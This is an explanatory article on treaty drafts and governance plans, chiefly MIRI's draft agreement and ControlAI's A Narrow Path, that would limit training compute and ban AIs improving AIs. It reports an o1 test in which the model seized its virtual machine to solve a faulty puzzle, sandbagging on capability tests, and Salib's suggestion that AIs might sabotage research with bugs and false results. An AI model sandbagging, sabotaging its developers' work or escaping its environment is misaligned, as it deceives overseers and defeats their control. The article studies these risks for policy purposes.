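# Treaty drafts and governance plans against AI self-improvement and automated AI research

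## What automated AI research is and why treaties try to stop it with compute limits

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI, with little or no human direction. Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups and companies have drafted treaties and policy plans to prevent or slow it, often as part of a wider halt to dangerous AI. Most of the plans limit the amount of computation used to build an AI model, because governments have ways to measure computation but no agreed way to measure self-improvement. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, took some of its principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

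### How developers build a model and count the computation

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the system turns an input into an output. Developers set these weights through training. They start from random values, run text or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the right one, and use an optimisation procedure to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this over trillions of words and word fragments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions, and stress that nobody can work out a model's reasons or goals by reading its weights.

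Post-training follows the first and usually largest training run. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to a high score. Post-training also changes the weights. Inference means running the trained model, which normally leaves the weights unchanged. It includes a chatbot's reply, but also a thousand copies of a model writing code and planning experiments for a week, so a limit on training alone does not restrict an AI system that can already do research.

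The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. For a training run the total is roughly

chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second in the number format usual for training. At 40% utilisation for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), 1,000 H100s perform 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million, or about 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP. Twice the chips for half the time gives the same total, so the total measures the size of a run but not its speed. Limits on running AI are therefore set as a rate, in FLOP per second.

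People disagree about which operations to include in the total. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports a dispute over whether to count only the first large training run or also post-training and inference. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) uses the broadest definition, which counts every computation whose result could have changed the model's output, including data preparation. The choice matters because under a narrow definition, a developer could keep the first run small and put the effort into stages that aren't counted.

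### From automated research to a feedback loop

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the work of building a leading AI model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting results and picking what to try next. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also reports that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that people remained clearly better at choosing goals.

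If AI takes over that remaining part, AI research becomes a loop called recursive self-improvement. One model finds a better training method, the company uses it to train a second model, and the second model, being better at research, finds the next improvement sooner. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965, writing that a machine that could design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in Conitzer, 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*).

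The "self" in "self-improvement" is slightly misleading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through many AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres, and does not require one program to rewrite its own code. The gains from each cycle only have to add to the capacity for the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists model architectures, search algorithms, chip designs and manufacturing processes among the possible gains.

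Using more AI in research leads to runaway self-improvement only if each gain in research ability produces enough further research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next gain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this condition as a "reproduction number", by analogy with epidemics, and the threshold is 1. If each gain leads to another half its size, the total never exceeds twice the first gain (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), but if each leads to another 1.2 times its size, the total grows without limit. Nobody has measured this number for a real company, but bottlenecks lower it. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at the old pace, the whole would go only ten times faster. Anthropic says that human review of code has already become such a bottleneck.

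Whether research counts as "automated" is a matter of degree. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (October 2026) describes a five-level scale by researchers in China that runs from human-led development to systems that direct their own development. Conitzer raises a case that is awkward for anyone drafting a law, in which the AI does everything and people only approve its proposals. They may stop understanding what they approve and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail who seldom goes against an opaque program's "high-risk" label for a defendant.

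That worry is one argument for treating the closing of the loop as the point after which people may lose control. Another is that today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic writes that these rare failures could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. A third argument is that progress could be too fast for people to catch mistakes. Scher and colleagues expect that AI systems doing the research could reach far superhuman ability in months or a few years, leaving little time to notice a mistake, and they do not think anyone could correct it afterwards. OpenAI also called the loop potentially dangerous in a December 2025 post, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

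All of this is conjecture, because no one has seen the process run to completion. Conitzer acknowledges that it may stall and leave only somewhat better versions of familiar AI. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely but possible, and also imagines models that solve the safety problems themselves, or that are wise enough to stop if they can't. The treaty drafters respond that being too optimistic could be an irreversible mistake, so they want the limit set well below the point of danger.

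### Why the drafters count chips

A regulator would ideally judge a model by its abilities, which show only after training and which no one can reliably predict beforehand. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would reach dangerous levels. Tests on the trained model also have limits. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a prompt can significantly change a model's score, and they cite the UK's AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, for the view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

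Training computation is a rough substitute for measuring a model's capability. Models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call "scaling laws", but this is based on observation and could stop holding. The review therefore treats a compute threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out the models worth examining. The alternatives it surveys look worse. The number of parameters tracks training computation but is harder to monitor, and there is no standard measure of training data quality. The campaign group PauseAI includes expected abilities in its own threshold but concedes that this part may be hard to enforce.

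Chips are also easier to inspect than software. A leading training run needs thousands of them, they are expensive and specialised, and few companies can make them. Software, as *Keep the Future Human* observes, spreads easily and costs almost nothing to reproduce. A government that wants to control AI development at borders or factories therefore has to target the hardware.

Every compute limit is vulnerable to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same ability with fewer FLOP. A fixed cap therefore permits more capable models every year. Automated research makes this problem worse, because AI systems search for more efficient training methods largely through inference, which a training cap doesn't restrict, and the methods they find reduce the computation needed to train the next model. Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt must come before anyone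 has trained a system that can do this research. After that point, a government would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which is far more intrusive.

### Three ways to tie a limit to self-improvement

One way is to ban the activity itself. The campaign group ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, forbids AIs from improving other AIs. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* repeats the ban and applies it even to models too small to need a training licence. Such a ban directly targets the danger, but enforcing it requires defining "improving" and detecting it within a company's ordinary computing work.

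Another way is to cap training compute so low that no one ever builds a system able to do the research. MIRI's draft does this and also bans research into better algorithms, because of the weakness just described. *Keep the Future Human* sets much higher caps, and it limits how fast AI may run as well as how much compute may be used to train it. Inspectors can check a cap without judging what a model is for, but a cap also rules out large models that would have done no harm.

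The remaining approach is to agree in advance to halt when the dangerous ability appears. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose in their review, would require states to pause a model's development if safety institutes find its risk unacceptable. The US think tank IFP suggested a milder version in 2026, in which companies that cross a threshold of automated research would have incentives to shift resources towards applications or safety work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also describes a response to danger as it emerges, but through deterrence, with states threatening to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A trigger imposes little burden until it is met, but it depends on the same tests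 whose immaturity led drafters to limit compute instead. The model that meets the trigger also already exists by the time the halt begins.

### Would a capable AI want to improve itself?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the main objection to drawing the line here. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that AI systems able to improve themselves would usually have good reason not to, and that regulators who focus on this unlikely danger waste effort they could put into likelier ones, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Salib writes of AIs "fearing" and "wanting" things as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.

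The argument is that an AI building a more capable successor would face the same risk people do, because it too would have to give a stronger system the right goals. Suppose a system that makes paper clips considers building such a successor. If it gives the successor a different goal, the two compete for resources and the successor wins. Copying the goal does not help if each system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself. Even a shared scoring rule fails, because training often instils a goal that was only correlated with the score. The first system may have come to value bending metal into clips. Its successor, trained on the same score, may discover that casting them is quicker and come to value casting, which would be a disaster by the first system's standards.

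Salib argues that the first AI able to improve itself should already see the danger of doing so and have no remedy for it. Seeing the danger takes less ability than improving AI, since most people can follow the argument but only a few can advance the field, and no one has yet solved the problem of aligning an AI's goals. Salib predicts that AI will plateau at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", and thinks a handful of such systems might coordinate to hold back more easily than rival companies do.

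This is a serious argument about what an independent AI with its own goals might do. It depends on the system having goals that a successor would threaten, and a model that simply carries out its instructions may have none. As Salib acknowledges, the argument applies to almost none of the research that people direct. People could build superhuman AI without any self-improving AI, and one route the paper lists is running millions of human-level AIs that coordinate freely. Salib also acknowledges that the argument does not address people improving AI with AI tools that are unaware of their own goals, which the paper calls "a serious danger."

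The plans mainly concern companies that use AI to do AI research, and the evidence since 2024 shows little sign of that work slowing down. Conitzer asked a commercial AI to train a language model from scratch and then improve it, and it did both with no further guidance. That is a weak test, because the new model was far less capable than the AI that made it and posed no threat to it. Anthropic's experience is stronger evidence. The company uses Claude for a growing share of its work on new models, and Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in the six months to May 2026. This does not refute the predicted plateau, which holds only if the AIs get their way, but so far companies have decided how fast the work proceeds.

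Salib suggests that AIs that don't want stronger successors might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code and produce false results that lead them into dead ends. Salib presents this as a way AIs might save people from themselves. Even if that is right, it would not be entirely reassuring, because the AIs doing the research would already be deceiving the people in charge of it.

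## ControlAI's A Narrow Path: a ban on AIs improving AIs

Of the main plans, ControlAI's A Narrow Path most directly targets companies handing AI research over to AI. A year earlier, ControlAI's director, Andrea Miotti, had co-written a treaty that relied mostly on compute limits and did not restrict better training methods. A Narrow Path is meant to close part of that gap by forbidding AI systems from doing AI research.

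### The 2023 treaty and its two thresholds

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* sets two limits on the computation that goes into a model. Above the Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10^24 FLOP, states must prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, whether civilian or military. Above the Danger Threshold, which starts at 10^21 FLOP, developers may proceed but must show that they follow safeguards such as information security, outside audits and forecasts of dangerous capabilities. A single H100 at 40% utilisation reaches 10^21 FLOP in about a month, so a university group could afford to train a model in the regulated range. MIRI's draft has the same 10^24 ceiling but starts its regulated range ten times higher, at 10^22.

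The treaty's definition of a FLOP as a 32-bit operation would weaken both limits. Developers now do most of their training arithmetic with 16-bit or smaller numbers, which chips process faster. Read literally, the definition leaves out most of the work in a modern training run, and a developer's lawyers would argue for that reading.

The treaty also bans human-level AI, artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence, however little computation went into them, but it has no test for any of the three. It mentions AI development only in its definition of superintelligence, as one of several fields in which such a system might outperform people. A narrow system that excelled at AI research but was mediocre at everything else could stay legal below 10^24 FLOP, unless a state decided that it fell under the treaty's catch-all for "highly dangerous" AI.

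The drafters saw that a fixed limit would weaken over time. They define "algorithmic improvement" as any advance in algorithms, methods or architectures that reduces the computation, data, time or money needed to develop advanced AI, or that makes AI more capable. This definition would cover most of what AI researchers do, but no article forbids algorithmic improvement. The treaty responds to it by lowering the thresholds. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them, and a future international agency would be responsible for adjusting them.

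How well this works depends on the pace of research. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. To keep the limit at the same level of ability, the agency would have to lower it from 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. An annual meeting could keep up with that. If AI systems were doing the research and the same gain arrived every two months, the limit would be far out of date by the next meeting. The treaty also has no voting rule for changing a threshold, and the agency responsible for changes would not exist at the start, since states promise only to negotiate its creation "in good faith".

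### Whether a public consortium may exceed the cap

A cap that applied to everyone would also prevent research on models above it, but the drafters want people to learn eventually how to control such models. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a policy paper from the same period, proposes a global compute cap and a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would put advanced AI under democratic oversight. The treaty's international agency would have a similar job, researching "highly powerful" systems to understand how to control them.

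Supporters of a cap disagree about whether such an agency may exceed the limit that binds everyone else, and the treaty does not settle the question. The article that contains the ban makes no exception for the agency, but a later article allows the agency to lift the Moratorium Threshold once it has "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The agency would therefore have to prove that it can safely build systems it is banned from building. An exemption would solve this problem by letting the agency's researchers work on models above the cap.

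The exemption would let one laboratory do what the treaty otherwise bans as too dangerous for anyone, and a mistake there would be as bad as a mistake at a company. States would also have strong reasons to fight over who runs the laboratory and who sees its results first. The case for an exemption is therefore strongest if the consortium also has a ceiling, higher than the one for companies but well short of superintelligence. ControlAI proposes roughly this in its later plan.

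### Three phases and four safety conditions

*A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024, proposes a plan in three phases. Phase 0, Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries would adopt immediately to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that rivalry between states doesn't undo those laws. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would develop a theory of intelligence and ways to measure it, and engineers would use both to build powerful AI that remains under human control.

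In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview from the same month, Miotti describes the 20 years as a forcing function. With a definite number, the drafters have to ask whether their measures, taken together, would hold for that long, which Miotti compares to checking a mathematical proof. *A Narrow Path* estimated that superintelligence could arrive in 3 to 15 years. The lower figure comes partly from a forecast by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the upper one allows for a slowdown in scaling that better algorithms partly offset. Miotti thinks governments could build the necessary institutions and science in less than 20 years but would be foolish to count on it.

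Phase 0 rests on four conditions:

- No AIs improving other AIs.
- No AIs capable of breaking out of their environment.
- No unbounded AIs, meaning systems whose abilities the developer cannot predict and limit in advance.
- A limit on general intelligence, so that no AI becomes superhuman across general tasks.

Miotti's example of a breakout is a 2024 test in which OpenAI gave its o1 model a computer security puzzle that turned out to be faulty. The model gained control of the virtual machine around it, started a fresh environment and solved the puzzle there. Miotti acknowledges that the model never left the server, and people disagree about whether this was a breakout. He sees the disagreement as a reason to have outside inspectors decide such cases under clear rules.

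The rule against unbounded AIs is modeled on civil engineering, where a designer knows how much load a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it. Some AI already meets that standard. A developer can be confident that a network trained only to find cancer in medical images won't hack a computer, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, produces only protein structures. A general chatbot is much harder to bound. Miotti would accept any convincing demonstration that a dangerous ability is missing, such as proof that the training data contained no chemistry and the model had not worked it out some other way.

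The first two conditions protect the others. A regulator approves a model as it was on the day of the inspection. If the model can then improve itself, help build a better one, or get out of the environment in which the regulator examined it, the approval is worth little. Miotti calls the ban on AIs improving AIs a necessary condition for any safety regime, because without it every other limit becomes easy to break.

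### Found systems and the "major role" test

A ban on "AIs improving AIs" needs a definition of AI, and the usual ones are too wide. They would also cover compilers and other tools that programmers have used for decades to improve software. ControlAI therefore coined the term "found system" for a system that an optimisation procedure finds, as it does the weights of a large language model, rather than one that people write line by line. The ban applies to found systems that improve other found systems. People may still improve AI models, and handwritten code may still optimise other handwritten code.

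The distinction also keeps the ban from outlawing all training. A training procedure is a program that improves an AI model, millions of times in a single run, but it is not a found system because people wrote it. The definition doesn't depend on size, so a small neural network trained on a laptop is a found system and a huge handwritten program is not.

The definition alone would miss an indirect route, in which a language model writes a better training program, an engineer runs it, and the program adjusts the weights of the next model. Strictly speaking, the language model has improved only a piece of code. The plan addresses this with a broader rule that no AI may have "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs", as quoted in *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024), a blog post written in the month the plan appeared.

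According to *Critique of The Narrow Path*, the plan exempts an AI that writes "trivial functions" and a coding assistant such as GitHub Copilot that corrects typos. It forbids a language model from training itself by optimising its own parameters. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti said the ban should mainly stop developers from using GPT-4 to help considerably with the development of GPT-5. He said it would be fine to use AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development or to design chips. The chip exemption is large, since better chips are one of the ways the self-improvement loop can run. A cap on total FLOP would still bind a developer with faster chips, but that developer would reach the cap sooner.

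Miotti gave no clear verdict when asked about an OpenAI researcher who has a language model write code and then uses that code to improve OpenAI's systems. Miotti thinks the danger rises as people delegate a larger share of the work to a machine they don't understand. In this view, companies should have protocols against full recursive self-improvement and teach their staff that it is dangerous, and courts can settle the edge cases. Many laws work this way, and judges have been interpreting "reasonable" care for centuries. But courts usually rule after the event, and the process the plan aims to prevent could run out of control before anyone has time to react.

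### The compute limits serve a different condition

The plan also limits computation. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the compute measures and the licensing system are meant mainly to limit general intelligence, the fourth condition, rather than to enforce the ban. The bans on self-improvement and breakout are separate rules, necessary whatever the size of the model. Miotti calls compute the best available proxy for intelligence but a poor one to rely on alone.

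ControlAI's brief on a national AI regulator gives the numbers and turns the plan's approach into three licences. A developer needs a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s about a month at 40% utilisation. To get the licence, the developer must submit a plan for reducing risks, including a procedure for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable ones. The threshold is ten times the 2023 treaty's Moratorium Threshold, above which training is banned rather than licensed.

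A Narrow Path would require cloud providers and data centres to hold a compute licence if they operate above 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly the top speed of 100 H100s. They would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Developers who build on a licensed model would need an application licence. Approval would be automatic unless the new product makes the model significantly more capable, so that developers can't get a modest model approved and then upgrade it without further review.

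The four prohibitions also apply below these thresholds. If a company broke one, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. Covering small models matters for self-improvement because a small model that is good at research may be more dangerous than a large one that isn't. But the regulator would have no register of these small models, because their developers don't have to ask for permission.

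### Breakout time and the limit per data centre

A cap on training runs has an obvious weakness. A company with an enormous data centre can obey the cap for years and then break it in a week. *A Narrow Path* therefore adds a limit on the total computing power of each data centre, which Miotti describes to the Future of Life Institute Podcast as "pretty high". The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where "breakout time" means how long a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb once it decided to cheat. For AI, it is roughly

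breakout time = FLOP needed for the forbidden model ÷ (FLOP/s available × utilisation).

The 10^17 FLOP/s in the regulator brief is the threshold for requiring a licence, not the cap, but it can illustrate how limiting a data centre's computing speed slows training. A data centre of exactly that size, at 40% utilisation, would need 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about eight years, to perform 10^25 FLOP. One 100 times larger would need a month. Miotti wants a limit low enough that anyone who cheated would have to smuggle in more chips and would still need years to train the larger model. Inspectors could enforce it with existing methods, because large data centres are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity.

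Both the computation required and the computing power available can change, however. If researchers find methods that need a tenth of the computation, eight years becomes less than ten months. If the operator also uses ten times the permitted chips, it becomes about a month. Automated research would speed up the discovery of more efficient methods, so the calculation is only as reliable as the ban on AIs improving AIs. The compute limits that serve the general-intelligence condition therefore depend on the self-improvement condition to remain effective.

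A developer could also spread one training run over many data centres, each within its limit. Miotti answers that the chips would then have to exchange data over long distances, which is slow, and that sanctions would deter countries from helping. The slowness is a real obstacle, but engineers are working to reduce it for commercial reasons. A limit on each data centre also doesn't cap the number of data centres, so licensing and international monitoring would have to limit total computing power.

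The plan adds a capability test to catch gains that counting FLOP would miss. Governments would compare AI systems with human remote workers on the same tasks, and a system that did better would count as having crossed a compute threshold even if it was trained with little compute. Miotti prefers this to the usual benchmarks, which rank AIs against each other and which developers soon learn to beat. The test is also relevant to self-improvement because people can do AI research, so an AI that matches a capable remote worker at everything could probably do it too, and could do it faster.

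Miotti admits that the first versions of such a test would be crude, and compares them to early temperature measurement, when people put one hand in cold water and the other in hot and noted the difference. The test makes sense as a supplement to the compute thresholds. It could not replace the ban, because the ban applies during the research and the test, like any test of a finished model, comes afterward.

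### The international bodies of Phase 1

National laws would not last if other countries ignored them, so Phase 1 proposes two institutions to prevent that. One of them, the International AI Safety Commission, would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Miotti said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the commission would monitor stocks of computing power, check that countries enforce the safety conditions, and make sure each has a licensing system. Countries could also check on one another.

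The other body is the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. It would do more advanced research than private companies may do, under the kind of security that protects state secrets, and would share the results with member countries once it had shown them to be safe. Its goal would be "transformative" AI that people can control. The plan thus answers a question the 2023 treaty left open, by letting a public body go further than everyone else but still forbidding it to develop superintelligence.

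GUARD is also the main reward for joining. The interviewer asked why a country such as Nigeria would sign up if it could grow faster outside the agreement. He also asked whether it would ever see the benefits, since a discovery useful for medicine may also be useful for weapons. Miotti partly conceded the second point, saying that a more powerful version of AlphaFold could help someone design a new pathogen, so GUARD might release some results only to member governments. A country deciding whether to join would want to know who decides which results to restrict, because large powers have seldom freely shared technology that has military uses.

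Miotti argues that cooperation is worth trying because countries have restricted technologies before and have no good alternative. They set up nuclear inspections during the Cold War, banned biological weapons, and quickly turned against human cloning although it might have been profitable. If they don't cooperate on superintelligence, Miotti expects one of them to eventually try to stop the others by force, and some of the others have nuclear weapons. However, Miotti acknowledges that some states have broken the ban on biological weapons. The precedents also differ from AI in that companies around the world weren't already using any of these technologies daily when governments decided to restrict them.

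### The objection that the ban costs too much or does too little

*Critique of The Narrow Path* accepts most of the plan but calls the ban on AIs improving AIs extreme. It finds the bans on breakout and on unbounded AIs reasonable, and perhaps the limit on general intelligence too. It argues that the line between a major and a minor role is so blurred that regulators would either draw it too strictly and outlaw ordinary programming at AI companies, or draw it too loosely to stop anything important.

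The post gives the everyday example of a "hyperparameter search", which researchers often run to try out many training settings, such as how large each adjustment to the weights should be, and keep the best. An AI can write the code for this in seconds. The writer would call that a trivial function, though its whole purpose is to make a model better. Many programmers also have an AI assistant draft a function, which they then edit. They could have written it themselves more slowly, and it isn't clear how much time an assistant has to save before its role becomes major. Companies would have a strong incentive to push against any limit, since research is their main business.

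The post also argues that the ban adds little to the other three conditions. The writer sees it as addressing two further dangers, that a company accidentally sets off an explosion in capabilities and that a malicious group uses AI to build a dangerous model sooner. The writer regards the first as controversial and thinks other measures would deal better with the second. The post recommends a cheaper plan built around "control evaluations", which test whether a developer could keep an AI in check even if the AI were trying to cause harm. The writer held these views only "semi-weakly" and thought there might be a strong counterargument.

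ControlAI replied that the definition of found systems had already reduced the burden, because the ban exempts handwritten software and so affects only a small part of the activity that people call AI. That is true of the software industry as a whole, but it helps an AI company less, because its programmers work all day with ChatGPT or comparable assistants, which are all found systems. The reply also does not resolve the "major role" problem. It settles which systems the ban covers, but the critic had asked how much help from such a system is too much.

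ControlAI's case for the ban is stronger than the argument that the ban adds little. Compute thresholds become a weaker limit on general intelligence with every improvement in algorithms, and the remote-worker test detects the resulting gains in capability only after they have happened. The ban is the only one of the four conditions that acts on the source of those improvements, though it covers only the ones that come from AI. The danger of an accidental explosion in capabilities is also less speculative than it was in 2024, because companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does.

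The same change has strengthened the objection about the ban's burden on companies. The critic's hard cases in 2024 were code for a hyperparameter search and functions that an assistant drafted and a programmer edited. Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, which is hard to call a minor role. The blurred line therefore matters less, because a leading company is already well past it. But a government that adopted the ban today would have to make companies give up tools they already depend on. The critic expected companies to resist any rule that hindered their research, and the ban would now hinder far more of it.

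### What the 2025 red-teaming found

In June 2025 Apart Research, an organisation that runs short research competitions on AI safety, held a sprint in which participants looked for weaknesses in the plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* preserves the summary of an entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who reviewed all six of the plan's policies. Giftson found vague definitions, technically unsound rules on AI capabilities, too few incentives for states to join, an unfair licensing system and no preparation for rare, extreme events. The entry proposes oversight that starts with chip manufacturing, and a moratorium on general AI until the tools for analysing it are adequate. Even with these changes, Giftson did not expect the plan to guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

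The sprint's reviewer highlighted the lack of incentives in Phase 0 and "sandbagging", in which an AI does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging could undermine the remote-worker test, because a model that underperformed would be judged less capable than a person, and a developer who wanted to avoid the licensing rules would have no reason to investigate.

Another participant examined how the plan would work in China and found problems that it hardly addresses. The plan calls for national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", which China's political system does not readily allow. Local officials might also protect an AI company that brought jobs and prestige to their province. When the central government tried to reduce air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors until Beijing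 sent its own inspectors. The participant suggested aiming for competence and outside verification instead of independence, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside national agencies.

The same entry describes how a laboratory could get around the licences by training several models that each stay below the threshold and then merging them into a stronger one. A regulator who saw only the paperwork for the separate models would miss the jump in ability. Adding up the computation used for all the components would solve much of this problem, which could arise in any country. It is harder to stop a whole state from defecting. A country that depends on foreign chips has good reason to comply, but less so as it learns to make its own. The plan does not address states backing out until Phase 1, and by then Phase 0 may already have failed because the most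 important countries never joined.

Both were short competition entries, and neither tested the plan on real regulators or companies. Their agreement about incentives is still some evidence, because one checked the policies in turn and the other followed them through a single country's politics. Neither focuses mainly on the ban on AIs improving AIs, but the weaknesses they describe would undermine it too, because it relies on the same regulators as the rest of Phase 0 and gives them less to measure.

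### How ControlAI has restated the ban since

ControlAI now lobbies for the plan it wrote, and the wording of the ban has changed. In the regulator brief, ControlAI proposes forbidding AIs from building or upgrading other AIs, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The original ban applied only to found systems, whereas this one emphasizes them but is not limited to them. It also drops the exemption for minor help. Elsewhere, the same brief lists the forbidden ability as "autonomous self-improvement", which is much narrower. A company whose engineers direct an AI as it builds the next model would violate the broader wording but could plausibly claim to comply with the narrower one.

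ControlAI's follow-up campaign, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, asks citizens and organisations in each country to press their lawmakers for these policies until there is enough support for a treaty. It calls for a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and on its "precursors", including automated AI research and hacking. Before running an AI, companies would have to demonstrate that it will not use a forbidden capability. This puts the burden of proof on the companies, which helps because the ban is hard to police from outside. ControlAI reports that more than 20 British parliamentarians, over a third of those it had briefed, backed the campaign in under three months, and that it has drafted bills for the UK and the US.

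The campaign has also become more sceptical of restricting hardware by itself. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, ControlAI opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States, arguing that it would constrain only one part of the supply chain. Companies could build abroad, improve their algorithms or find another path, and Chinese companies would carry on. ControlAI would instead prohibit superintelligence directly and treat its precursors separately. This is consistent with its 2024 reasoning, which used compute only as a proxy. It also makes the definition of automated AI research more important, but the campaign lists such research as a precursor without defining it.

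## MIRI's draft agreement: how its training limits are set

The draft agreement from MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, California, relies on a low cap on training, which largely removes the need to define automated AI research. None of its 20 definitions covers automated research or self-improvement.

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published the draft in November 2025. It follows *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. At first, these two would be the only members of its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would check training runs and propose changes to the limits. Scher and colleagues republished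 the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026 with the same thresholds.

### Why a ban on superintelligence needs low limits

Article I forbids states to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI). Article II defines ASI as any AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not use this definition as a test, because a model that met it would already be the disaster the agreement is meant to prevent. Article II therefore has the coalition presume that anyone who trains an AI above the limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI, even if they say they only wanted a better chatbot.

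Scher and colleagues want to halt AI progress well short of superintelligence, before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research. They expect such a system to come first, and the forecasts they cite put the median date for it between 2028 and 2033.

This aim requires lower limits. A system that can do AI research needs less ability than one that could defeat humanity, so it probably takes less computation to train. A limit just low enough to rule out superintelligence might still permit an automated researcher, which could then find a way to build superintelligence within the limit. The limit therefore has to be below the amount needed to train an automated researcher. Nobody knows what that amount is, according to MIRI's post explaining the limits, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

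### The three thresholds and how to count towards them

Article IV bans training runs above the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Developers need permission for runs between the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP and the Strict Threshold. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the coalition. Post-training runs are banned above a separate Strict Post-training Threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

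These limits are low by the standards of existing law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. Both laws impose extra duties on developers who exceed the threshold but still allow the training.

The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches over training settings if they update the parameters. A developer therefore can't escape the limits by keeping the first run small.

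Article II also defines how to count a FLOP, since chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths. The draft counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. For example, a training run of 1.5 × 10^24 8-bit operations equals 7.5 × 10^23 16-bit operations if the conversion is proportional to length, as in the draft's formula for chip speed. The 16-bit figure is within the limit, but the higher figure applies, so the run is illegal. Using 32-bit numbers doesn't help either, because each operation would count as two. The rule avoids the loophole in the 2023 treaty's 32-bit definition.

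MIRI concedes that the accounting has technical ambiguities. For example, Article IV limits each run but gives no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP would together come close to the Strict Threshold, and a developer could argue that it did not have to report any of them. A final text would have to count all of a model's training.

### Where the numbers come from

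Scher and colleagues set the Strict Threshold slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and was near the state of the art in August 2025. They did not expect models trained within this limit to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time. The limit would also have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

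The Monitored Threshold has a similar basis. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP had so far appeared harmless, and supervising training above that level would let the Technical Body see whether a given amount of computation was producing more capable models than before. Under Article XIII, the body could test models trained in this range and use the results to revise the limits.

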